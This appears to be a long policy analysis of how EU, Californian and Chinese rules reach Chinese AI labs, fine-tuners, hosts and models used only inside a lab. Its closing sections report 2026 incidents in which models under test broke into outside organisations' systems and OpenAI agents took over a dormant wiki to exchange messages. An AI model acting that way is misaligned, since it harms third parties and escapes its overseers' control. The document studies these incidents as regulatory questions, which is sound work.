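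DeepSeek's V4 documentation seems to be written with European readers in mind. Several of its headings, such as "Methods of distribution and licenses" and "Technical means for model integration", match the model documentation form in the EU Code. It leaves out the form's sections on training compute and energy use. Omitting them from a public document breaks no rule, because the Code lets companies share those details only with the AI Office. But an outsider would need the compute figure to tell whether V4 is a systemic-risk model.

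The document describes the training data only in broad categories: public and licensed material for pre-training, then question-and-answer pairs from DeepSeek's research team, a small portion of them potentially based on user inputs. For V4, DeepSeek reused the sentences about public and licensed data almost unchanged from an older document. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a yearly Stanford University index, had already considered the earlier wording and given the company a score of zero for its disclosure of how it acquires data.

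Notifications to the AI Office are not public, so any of the six labs may have told it about a model above 10^25. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would settle this for any lab that appears on it. No Chinese lab seems to have published a document under SB 53 either, but that law requires nothing from them if none has crossed 10^26.

Chinese developers have also stayed out of the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. In early August, the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese company among the named signatories, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

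### DeepSeek and the data protection authorities

European regulators first tested their power over a Chinese lab under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Like the AI Act, it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its chatbot soon topped app store rankings. By early February, four national authorities had looked into DeepSeek, according to Agence Europe's *European digital regulators take aim at DeepSeek, Chinese artificial intelligence company*.

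Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

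DeepSeek's reply was legally weak. Its chatbot was available to Italians and had been near the top of the country's download charts, and a company can offer a service in Italy without having an office there. But a regulator can do little when a company with no presence in the country denies that the law applies. The Garante's order could keep the app from new users, but anyone in Italy could still download and run the R1 model.

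In May 2025 the Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China, bring the transfers into line with EU law, or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two American companies then had to decide whether to remove the app in Germany, and neither is known to have done so.

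DeepSeek did cooperate in two other cases. South Korea's privacy regulator found problems with how DeepSeek handled personal data, and in February 2025 the company suspended new downloads there. It changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April. Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2025 over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that a chatbot can invent facts. The authority closed the case around the end of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

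The difference probably lies in what the regulators asked for. DeepSeek could easily add a clearer warning or revise its privacy policy, but keeping European data out of China would have forced it to rebuild its service. The later Italian case also shows that the company had stopped claiming that European law did not apply to it.

In *DeepSeek One Year Later*, Christakis and Raj (2026) contrast this scrutiny with DeepSeek's worldwide growth. They argue in the summary that European action against the company may have made Europe more dependent on American AI infrastructure. This is plausible for chatbots, since someone in Rome who loses DeepSeek's app will probably turn to ChatGPT. It is less convincing for open-weight models, which European companies can run on their own machines without sending data to China or the United States.

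### The AI Office and the compute threshold

The AI Office could not use its formal powers in 2025, but it was closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. The AI Act's rules on models do not deal directly with surveillance by a foreign state, so the office had little power to solve that problem.

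DeepSeek also raised doubts about the Act's main threshold, 10^25 FLOP of training compute, by claiming to have trained a model close to the best American ones at a fraction of the usual cost. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* (2025) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier saw reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Many models were probably passing it, but DeepSeek had shown that a lab could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Regnier said the threshold should change over time and that capability benchmarks should supplement it.

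Changing the compute threshold could not solve both problems. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 to spare older Western models, V4-Pro, and perhaps M3, would also escape any presumption of systemic risk. Lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would cover GLM-5 and remove the doubt about V4-Pro, but would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. Capability tests would handle efficient labs better. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider designating a model as popular as DeepSeek's, whatever its compute, but the Commission has not publicly designated one.

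### American restrictions

American measures against Chinese AI have left the public market in California largely open. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, so it lost some public-sector users, but the bans did not affect companies or private individuals. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts American exports to Zhipu but does not restrict its sales to Americans.

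American companies also distribute the models. NVIDIA, for example, hosts DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so a customer in San Francisco can use it without any contact with DeepSeek.

A copyright lawsuit may test California's reach over Chinese labs before the state does. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in federal court in Los Angeles over videos of their characters made with its Hailuo service. The defendants include Nanonoble, the provider named on MiniMax's EU form. A ruling on whether the court has power over these companies would help California judge its chances of enforcing SB 53. However, copyright owners in Los Angeles can point to local harm more easily than the state could in a dispute over a missing safety document.

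### Obstacles to enforcement

A lab with no assets in Europe can leave an EU fine unpaid, because national courts in the EU enforce the Commission's fines but no treaty obliges Chinese courts to do so. The fine might also be modest. Zhipu and MiniMax have turnover below 500 million euros, so their maximum fine is the fixed 15 million euros instead of 3 percent of turnover, though paying that much would still hurt companies of their size.

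Evidence may be harder to get from Chinese labs than money, because they need official approval to give data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement agency. It is unsettled whether the AI Office counts as one, but a cautious lab would ask the Chinese authorities before sending it training records or giving EU evaluators access to source code. If the authorities refused, the lab would have to break either Chinese or EU law. The August requests did not yet force that choice, because the AI Office could not fine a company merely for ignoring them.

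The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, but the provider cannot control copies of an open-weight model that others hold. If the Commission ordered DeepSeek to withdraw V4-Pro, DeepSeek could close its API to Europeans and take down its own downloads. However, the MIT licence would still let everyone who already had the files keep using and sharing them, and the order would not directly bind the other companies that host the model.

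EU institutions are among the users. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October 2026 that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on their own secure infrastructure. Running a model locally keeps data away from its developer, which removes the main concern of the privacy cases, but it does not show that the developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Some companies may not know they depend on these labs. Regulators worry about open-source software that relies heavily on Chinese AI, according to *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026).

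The AI Office also has few people for such cases, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The first formal investigations will probably concern American companies. The Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December and could open cases that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those companies' agents had hacked other firms, which is a good reason to start with them. But American labs are also easier to investigate, because they answer letters and have European business to protect.

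### Reasons for Chinese labs to comply

Alibaba and Tencent would find it harder than a small lab to ignore the EU AI Act. The maximum fine for Alibaba, at 3% of revenue, would be about $4 billion, and the group has European businesses whose assets and income regulators could reach. The Act bases the fine on the provider's turnover but leaves unclear whether that includes a parent company's revenue, so a group that put its models in a small subsidiary might argue for a much lower maximum.

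Chinese groups with European customers have usually dealt with EU regulators instead of denying their authority. Alibaba's shopping site AliExpress offered commitments under the Digital Services Act, including better tracing of sellers, and the Commission made them binding in June 2025. TikTok, which belongs to ByteDance, went to court after Ireland's data protection regulator fined it 530 million euros in 2025, partly for transferring Europeans' data to China. A company that appeals a fine still accepts that the regulator and the courts have power over it.

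App stores give regulators some leverage over labs with no European assets. DeepSeek changed its practices in South Korea while new downloads of its app were suspended, and a consumer app that is unavailable on iPhones loses much of its market. Regulators have less of this leverage over labs that mainly sell API access to other software companies.

European business customers may have more influence on those labs. 张 reports that Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen models into its product-design software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 percent when it moved to a DeepSeek model. A large manufacturer needs to know what is in the tools it sells, and can ask for documents as a condition of the contract. If the supplier refuses, the customer can now complain through a channel that the AI Office opened in August for companies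 that build on other firms' models (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But a customer that saves as much as Floxy did may not insist on the documents.

张 also sees a risk in complying, because Beijing might restrict the export of a lab's best models if the lab signs EU codes to win favor in Europe. So far Beijing has let such labs proceed. MiniMax completed its export registration three months after publishing its EU summary, and the registration covers both recent and forthcoming models, according to 每日经济新闻's *MINIMAX：已完成模型开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

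The size of a company's European business does not fully explain who has complied. Tencent fits the pattern. It once barred Europeans from using its HunyuanVideo model but has since announced that Hy3 is available worldwide, and Hy3 has a summary. But Alibaba has far more to lose in Europe than MiniMax, yet no summary has been found for Qwen, while MiniMax has a representative and a summary for its main model. Alibaba may have judged that the AI Office would not act soon, or it may have published documents that are hard to find. The AI Office could settle the matter by sending Alibaba a binding request, because Alibaba's European subsidiaries would face the consequences of a refusal.

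## When does hosting or fine-tuning a model make a company the regulated party?

A company that only hosts another firm's model normally has no duties under the EU AI Act's model rules or California's SB 53. Fine-tuning can make the company the model's provider in the EU, but usually only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. SB 53 is unclear about companies that fine-tune another firm's model. China's rules apply to whoever offers the service to the public, even if another company trained the model.

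### Hosting, fine-tuning and building a product

A company hosts a model when it stores the files for download, or runs the model on its own machines for customers, without changing it. It fine-tunes a model by training it further on new data, which changes the parameters. It builds a product when it puts the model inside its own app, often with written instructions and a set of documents for the model to consult. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank techniques by how far they customise a model, with prompts and settings at the low end, fine-tuning near the top, and distillation above it. Distillation produces a separate model, so whoever trains that model faces the ordinary tests for developers.

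The EU Act regulates importers and distributors of AI systems as well as providers. For general-purpose models, it regulates only the provider, as the European Commission explains in its answers to companies' questions. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market does not have to check that the model complies. The Commission also says that if a lab uploads its model to another company's repository, the lab is the provider. SB 53 likewise does not regulate a company that only hosts a model, because that company has not trained it.

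*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that the Act "barely contemplates" cloud and model platforms, although they have become influential intermediaries and could help monitor risks and share information. This criticism is fair, because a cloud company can see how customers use a model on its machines and can cut them off, while the lab that released the files often can do neither.

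### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act's recitals, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company that fine-tuned it becomes a provider. The European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls this the core test. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

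Few companies that fine-tune a model come close to the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters the same, so reaching the threshold depends on how much data a company trains on compared with the original lab. If the lab trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on a million of its own documents, at 2,000 tokens each, uses 2 billion tokens.

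The Commission made the threshold relative because each token takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would treat the same fine-tuning differently depending on the model's size. The 2025 draft did set a fixed threshold for systemic-risk models, a third of 10^25 operations, according to Pinsent Masons. The AI Office assumed at the time that no existing modification would exceed it.

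It is sometimes unclear who has modified a model. Many labs fine-tune models on data that customers upload, so the customer never holds the parameters. The European Commission decides such cases individually and considers control of the parameters a potentially important factor. A customer that fine-tunes through an API is therefore less likely to become a provider than one that downloads the model and trains it on its own chips.

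The guidelines also do not settle whether the compute used for successive small modifications is counted together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act counts training compute cumulatively in other contexts. If each modification were counted separately, a company could use 20 percent of the original model's training compute in March and another 20 percent in September without becoming a provider.

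### When the original compute is unknown

The one-third rule requires a figure that many labs keep secret. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses one of two fixed lines instead:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the upper EU threshold, if the original is a systemic-risk model
- about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, a third of the lower threshold, for any other general-purpose model

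When the original model is large, the fallback rule for companies that cannot find out its training compute is much stricter than the normal rule. If the model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it without becoming a provider, but a company that cannot find out can use only about a ninth of that. A customer can therefore become a provider because the lab kept the figure secret. The customer should ask the lab for the figure in writing before starting, or estimate it from the number of parameters and training tokens if the lab has published them.

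### What a modifier has to do

A company that becomes a provider by fine-tuning a model needs technical documentation only for its changes, and its copyright policy and public data summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative there.

The burden is much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. The European Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The guidelines limit the documentation, copyright policy and data summary to the modification, but they don't limit the safety duties this way. Such a limit would be hard to set, since a company can't sensibly test only the behaviour that came from its own fine-tuning.

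Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that it is unclear how a company that substantially modifies a model from before August 2025 should meet its duties when the original lab has until August 2027 to meet its own.

A company whose modifications fall below the one-third threshold has no model duties, and the guidelines do not make anyone else responsible for its changes. Orrick thinks the original provider is implicitly responsible, even though it did not make the changes and the Act does not oblige the modifier to tell it about them. Orrick suggests that labs write reporting duties, audit rights and indemnities into their licences. The maker of a model without systemic risk could lose its open-source exemption by adding such terms, because they restrict modification.

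### Products under a company's own brand

Most companies that build on a model do not fine-tune it. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold a platform of chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4 under its own name. The company had only changed the prompts and connected the model to customers' documents. It was unsure whether using its own brand made it a model provider, and concluded that it did not, because its changes did not significantly alter the model's risk. It was still the provider of an AI system, a role with separate duties.

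Branding matters more when a company releases a fine-tuned model as a separate model. The Act defines a provider partly by whose name is on the model, and Orrick reads the Commission's handbook on product rules as making a company responsible if it sells a modified model under its own name. But the guidelines make a modifier the provider "only if" the change is significant. A company that releases a lightly fine-tuned model under a new name therefore has a good argument that it is not the provider, though a court could disagree.

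*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that gaps in the definitions of "model" and "system" make it hard to tell who has a provider's duties when a company combines several components.

### Models whose makers exclude the EU

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that has trained nothing can become a model's provider if it sells a product in the EU containing a model whose maker has clearly excluded the EU market. For example, a Chicago company could become the provider of a Canadian lab's excluded model by building it into an app and selling the app in Spain.

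The Chicago company is worse off than a company that crosses the one-third line. It has made no modification to which its duties could be limited, so it seems to need documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary for the whole model. It probably does not know what the Canadian lab trained on. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the company also has the systemic-risk duties. Even if the model is old, the extension to August 2027 probably does not help, because the model was not on the EU market before August 2025.

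The Commission's rule is meant to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies with the Act. Without it, a lab could exclude the EU in its licence while its customers sold products there, and nobody would have to document the model. But the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed. The Chicago company did neither, so it could argue in court that the Commission has stretched the definition.

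The rule covers companies that build an excluded model into a system, but it does not expressly cover a cloud company that offers Europeans the model alone through an API. The same reasoning would apply to that company, but so would the same objection. A company that wants to sell in the EU therefore has reason to read the licence before it chooses a model. Tencent's HunyuanVideo licence, for example, excludes the EU, so a German studio that built the video generator into an editing app would break the licence and would probably also become the model's provider.

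### Fine-tuning under SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold but did not specify how to treat fine-tuning.

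A lab that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it itself with another 2 × 10^25 clearly has a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the operation count as cumulative across initial training and later modifications.

When one company fine-tunes another's model, the result may count as a frontier model even if the company that fine-tuned it does not count as a frontier developer. The words "a preceding foundation model" are not limited to the developer's own earlier model, so the total for a fine-tuned model seems to include the original run, whoever carried it out. But the definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold. A company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune somebody else's model has not used 10^26 in any ordinary sense.

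The better reading is therefore that the fine-tuned model can be a frontier model, but the original compute does not count as the fine-tuner's. The state could reply that the required amount is defined by a count that includes the original run, so anyone who starts from an existing model uses the compute that went into it. That argument is possible but awkward, because a student who downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it overnight would become a frontier developer, with a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state.

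Under the narrower reading, though, two companies could together produce a frontier model for which neither is responsible. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have dealt with this through a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from 2027 it would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with more than a set amount of compute. SB 53 has no such threshold, which suggests that lawmakers either did not want to regulate these companies or did not think about them.

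Under the broader reading, a fine-tuner would also need to know how much compute was used to train the original model, and SB 53 has no fallback rule for a fine-tuner that doesn't know. California's yearly review of the definitions would be a good time to recommend a clear rule for fine-tuners.

### Services built on another company's model in China

Under China's Interim Measures, the company that offers the service to the public is a provider even if it has never trained a model. Article 9 makes it responsible as the producer of the content, so it cannot blame the model's developer if its chatbot produces banned content. Article 7 requires it to use foundation models from lawful sources. If the developer is also a provider, the two companies have to divide the duties by contract.

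A company whose public app directly calls a filed model mainly benefits from a simpler procedure. It can usually register the app locally, because the regulator has already assessed the model. But the company is still the provider, with the same responsibility for what users see.

A company can lose this relief by fine-tuning a filed model, however little compute it uses. The content tests in the original filing measured the model's answers before fine-tuning, and a small amount of new data can change those answers. The company is then no longer simply calling the filed model, so it will probably need its own filing.

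In China, registration is not always enough for a company that uses another company's filed model. Apple registered its AI features for tablets and laptops but filed the iPhone version.

Hosting also has different legal consequences in China than in the EU or California. A cloud company that offers an unmodified model through an API to anyone who signs up is probably a provider there, but a company that only rents chips to the model's operator probably is not.

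### One model under the three regimes

Suppose a lab in Toronto trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and offers it worldwide. A software company in Boston downloads it, fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 operations and sells the result as a research assistant. If 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, the fine-tuning would cost about $28 million.

The EU threshold is a third of the original model's training compute, which here is 3 × 10^25 operations. The Boston company's fine-tuning used less than that, so the company normally does not become the model's provider. The Toronto lab is the provider, and it has systemic-risk duties because its model is above 10^25 operations. The compute estimates are somewhat uncertain, since the Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent. If the lab used less than 6 × 10^25 operations, the same fine-tuning would exceed a third of the original compute.

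Under California's rules, the Boston company's model appears to be a frontier model because the original training and the fine-tuning together used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The company is probably not a frontier developer, though it could be if a court counts the Toronto lab's compute toward its total. The lab used fewer than 10^26 operations, so this model does not make it a frontier developer either.

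None of these numbers matters in China. The Boston company would be a provider there if it opened the assistant to the public in Shanghai, but the Measures would not apply if it sold only in Europe and America.

Changing the facts moves the Boston company in and out of the rules:

| Change | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot learn or estimate the original compute | Provider of a systemic-risk model, because the line falls to 3.3 × 10^24 | No difference in law, but it cannot work out the total | No difference |
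| It fine-tunes with 4 × 10^25 operations | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Total of 1.3 × 10^26, with the same doubt about its status | No difference |
| It hosts the model without changing it | Not the provider | Not a frontier developer | Provider if it serves the mainland public |
| The Toronto lab has clearly excluded the EU, but the company sells its product there | Provider of a systemic-risk model | No difference | No difference |

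The result in the original example would have been different under the 2025 draft of the EU guidelines. The draft set a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would have made the Boston company a provider even though it knew the lab's figure.

### Western products built on Chinese models

Microsoft added R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to its Azure cloud in January 2025, and Amazon offered it as a managed service that March. Hosting R1 did not make either company its provider in the EU or a frontier developer in California, though both also train their own models. DeepSeek remained responsible for R1, so the EU's model rules give the AI Office little power over the large American companies that supply it to European customers.

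Companies that build products on these models are in a similar position. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Siemens is also building Qwen into its design software. If neither company has retrained the models on a very large scale, Alibaba is the model provider and each company is responsible only for its own AI system. But if Alibaba doesn't comply, the Commission could order it to withdraw a model that their products depend on.

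The American search company Perplexity went further in February 2025, when it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions the Chinese government censors. It used about 40,000 prompts, which would total 400 million tokens even at 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek trained the underlying base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Perplexity was therefore far below the one-third threshold, although the branding argument could still apply because it gave the model a new name.

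Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, is a stronger candidate for provider status. In March 2026 it launched a model called Composer 2. After users found traces of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the model, Cursor confirmed that it had started from K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base. By that figure, Cursor's own training used about three times the original compute, or nine times the EU threshold.

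Some of Cursor's compute may not count. For a model below the systemic-risk level, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, and reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate the attempts from which the model learns. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of its own training compute went into updates. Otherwise, it would have to argue that the change was not significant, which is hard when it presents the result as a new model.

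Composer 2 may also be above the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 operations. Pre-training Kimi K2, on which Moonshot built K2.5, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, the total was about 1.2 × 10^25, and Moonshot's further training for K2.5 would raise it. The Commission counts the compute behind existing parameters toward the threshold. A Western company could therefore become the provider of a systemic-risk model by building on a Chinese model that was itself below the threshold. The total is still far below 10^26, so Composer 2 would not be a frontier model in California on either reading of SB 53.

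### Is a third the right line?

Critics of the one-third rule mainly object that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks. Endal and colleagues warn that the rule may miss changes that use little compute but have large effects, and that those who modify a model may struggle to estimate how much compute was used to train the original. There is good evidence for the first point. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200, which would have bought less than a thousandth of the compute used to train it. Someone who did the same to a much more capable model today could make it far more dangerous while using far less than a third of its original training compute.

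The European Commission says the high threshold lets companies build on existing models without an excessive burden, and that modifiers should become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". A Commission spokesperson similarly noted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. The guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking, since companies may come to use more compute for modifications, and allow for a different approach later.

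The Commission can partly answer the example of removed safeguards, because the threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model, including its systemic risk. Under that test, a company that removed the safeguards from a systemic-risk model could become its provider after very little training. But the Commission's own summary of the guidelines gives the one-third threshold as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider, and omits that it is only indicative. A small company could reasonably conclude that it would not become a provider below that threshold.

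Several researchers have proposed alternatives. Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose looking at changes in the model's behaviour. Their approach would cover a dangerous modification that uses little compute, but a company would have to test the modified model before it knew whether the rules applied to it.

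Regulators could also put more of the burden on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring developers to prevent fine-tuning that exceeds a certain amount of compute or would weaken a model's safeguards. A lab that offers fine-tuning through its own API could do this, because it can inspect the data and refuse the job. The requirement would not work for open-weight models, because the lab cannot control what people do with the files after they download them.

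The one-third rule is reasonable for the documentation duties, because a company that uses that much compute has normally added a lot of data that regulators and copyright owners may want to know about. It is much weaker for systemic risk, where a modification's effect matters more than the compute it used. The Commission could keep the compute threshold for documentation and state that anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model, and then supplies it in the EU, becomes its provider regardless of compute.

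## Do the rules reach models used only inside a lab?

California's SB 53 partly covers models that a large developer uses only in-house, while China's Interim Measures do not cover them. Whether the EU's AI Act covers them is disputed. The Act excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the European Commission says the duties for the most capable models begin with training. The dispute became urgent in 2026, when models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached other organisations' systems.

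Internal use can last for months and often involves a lab's best models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Staff may use an unreleased model for legal or personnel work, or to design and train the next model. Pistillo, who works at the safety research company Apollo Research, thinks the last use is potentially the most worrying, because models that build their successors could improve faster than people can check them.

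### Testing and development before release

A lab's first argument that the EU Act doesn't cover an unreleased model would be Article 2(8), which, as quoted by Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Under Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this includes work on a future product. A separate exemption covers models built solely for scientific research.

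The Act's definitions also help the lab, because a developer becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. Recital 97 adds that the definition of a general-purpose AI model should not cover models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On the plain wording, a lab that trains a model, tests it for three months and then deletes it has no duties as a model provider.

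The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, run to gather data. A developer whose model gets out of a test environment it was never meant to leave was not running that kind of trial.

### The case for duties from the start of training

The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

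Parts of the Act support this, since they would make little sense if the Act did not apply at all before launch. The duty to notify the European Commission of a systemic-risk model usually arises long before release, and the Commission describes it as applying "when developing" such a model. Article 55 also requires providers to assess the systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

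The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile for a model that eventually launches. The lab becomes a provider at launch, and the AI Office can then ask how it assessed the model's risks during development. A model that never launches poses a harder problem for the Commission, because its developer may never become its provider.

The result may depend on what counts as one model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission counts the original provider's later training as part of the same model, even before release. Suppose a lab sells a model in Europe and keeps training the same base in-house, producing an experimental version that no outsider can use. On the Commission's reading, that version is part of a model already on the market, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) no longer covers the work. The lab would get a new exclusion only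 if it started a new pre-training run.

Under this reading, the Commission has a better argument than the debate over Article 2(8) suggests, because labs often build several versions on one base. But a lab could reply that an experimental version with much stronger abilities is a different model from the one it sells.

### Internal tools as AI systems

Pistillo finds another way to bring internal use under the Act, through its rules on AI systems. Combined with recital 97, the argument has three steps:

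1. A provider puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. An American lab that gives its staff in Dublin an assistant built on an unreleased model has arguably done this.
2. If a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.
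3. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it then adds that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to their obligations.

If all three steps hold, the full set of model duties applies to a systemic-risk model that staff in Dublin use for their daily work, even if no customer ever sees it. The weakness is that the second and third steps depend on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article. The lab could also avoid the first step by not giving its European staff access to the model.

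Apollo Research suggests that the EU AI Act might apply even to a system used only inside a lab, if the lab runs it abroad and gives its output to staff in the EU. The Act's rules for AI systems would then apply, but they contain little about catastrophic risk.

Pistillo concludes that the Act starts to apply when a lab begins to use a model internally, unless the lab developed and uses it solely for scientific research. The Act would not cover research and testing before that point. The Commission told MLex (2026) only that internal use, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

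### What the Code adds for signatories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code of Practice, and its safety chapter covers work before release. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must also treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Their reports to the AI Office must describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

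The reports are due when a model goes on the market, so a model that stays inside the lab may never have one. Incident reports have separate deadlines, with signatories given five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

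Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that regulators could check whether companies are following these commitments. A company that has signed up to them can hardly argue that its safety work starts at launch. But regulators could fine a company only for breaching the Act itself, so the argument over Article 2(8) would return as soon as they considered a fine.

### The testing incidents of 2026

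Five incidents became public between July and September. In four of them, a model being tested reached the systems of outside organisations. In the fifth, the wiki incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website and used it to exchange messages.

| Became public | Incident | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face | Filed |
| July | Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations | Not publicly confirmed |
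| September | OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki | Filed, at an undisclosed date |
| September | OpenAI's models reached RubyGems, a site that distributes software, in May | Missing, and required according to the Commission |
| September | A Google Gemini model accessed three companies' systems | Not publicly confirmed |

Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face attack. On 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the wiki incident, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report on it (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission refused to say when it received that report. The timing matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything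 in public.

The wiki incident also did not fit the Code's categories well, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. Outside researchers found the wiki, so a system that relies on developers to report incidents may miss the ones they overlook.

The RubyGems incident is the clearest example of the Commission applying its view of the law. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required, even though the incident happened during testing. By that account, the Commission thinks a test can create a duty to report. That duty has applied since August 2025, but the incident took place before the Commission could impose fines.

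### Released and unreleased models

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model it never released was the main driver of the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

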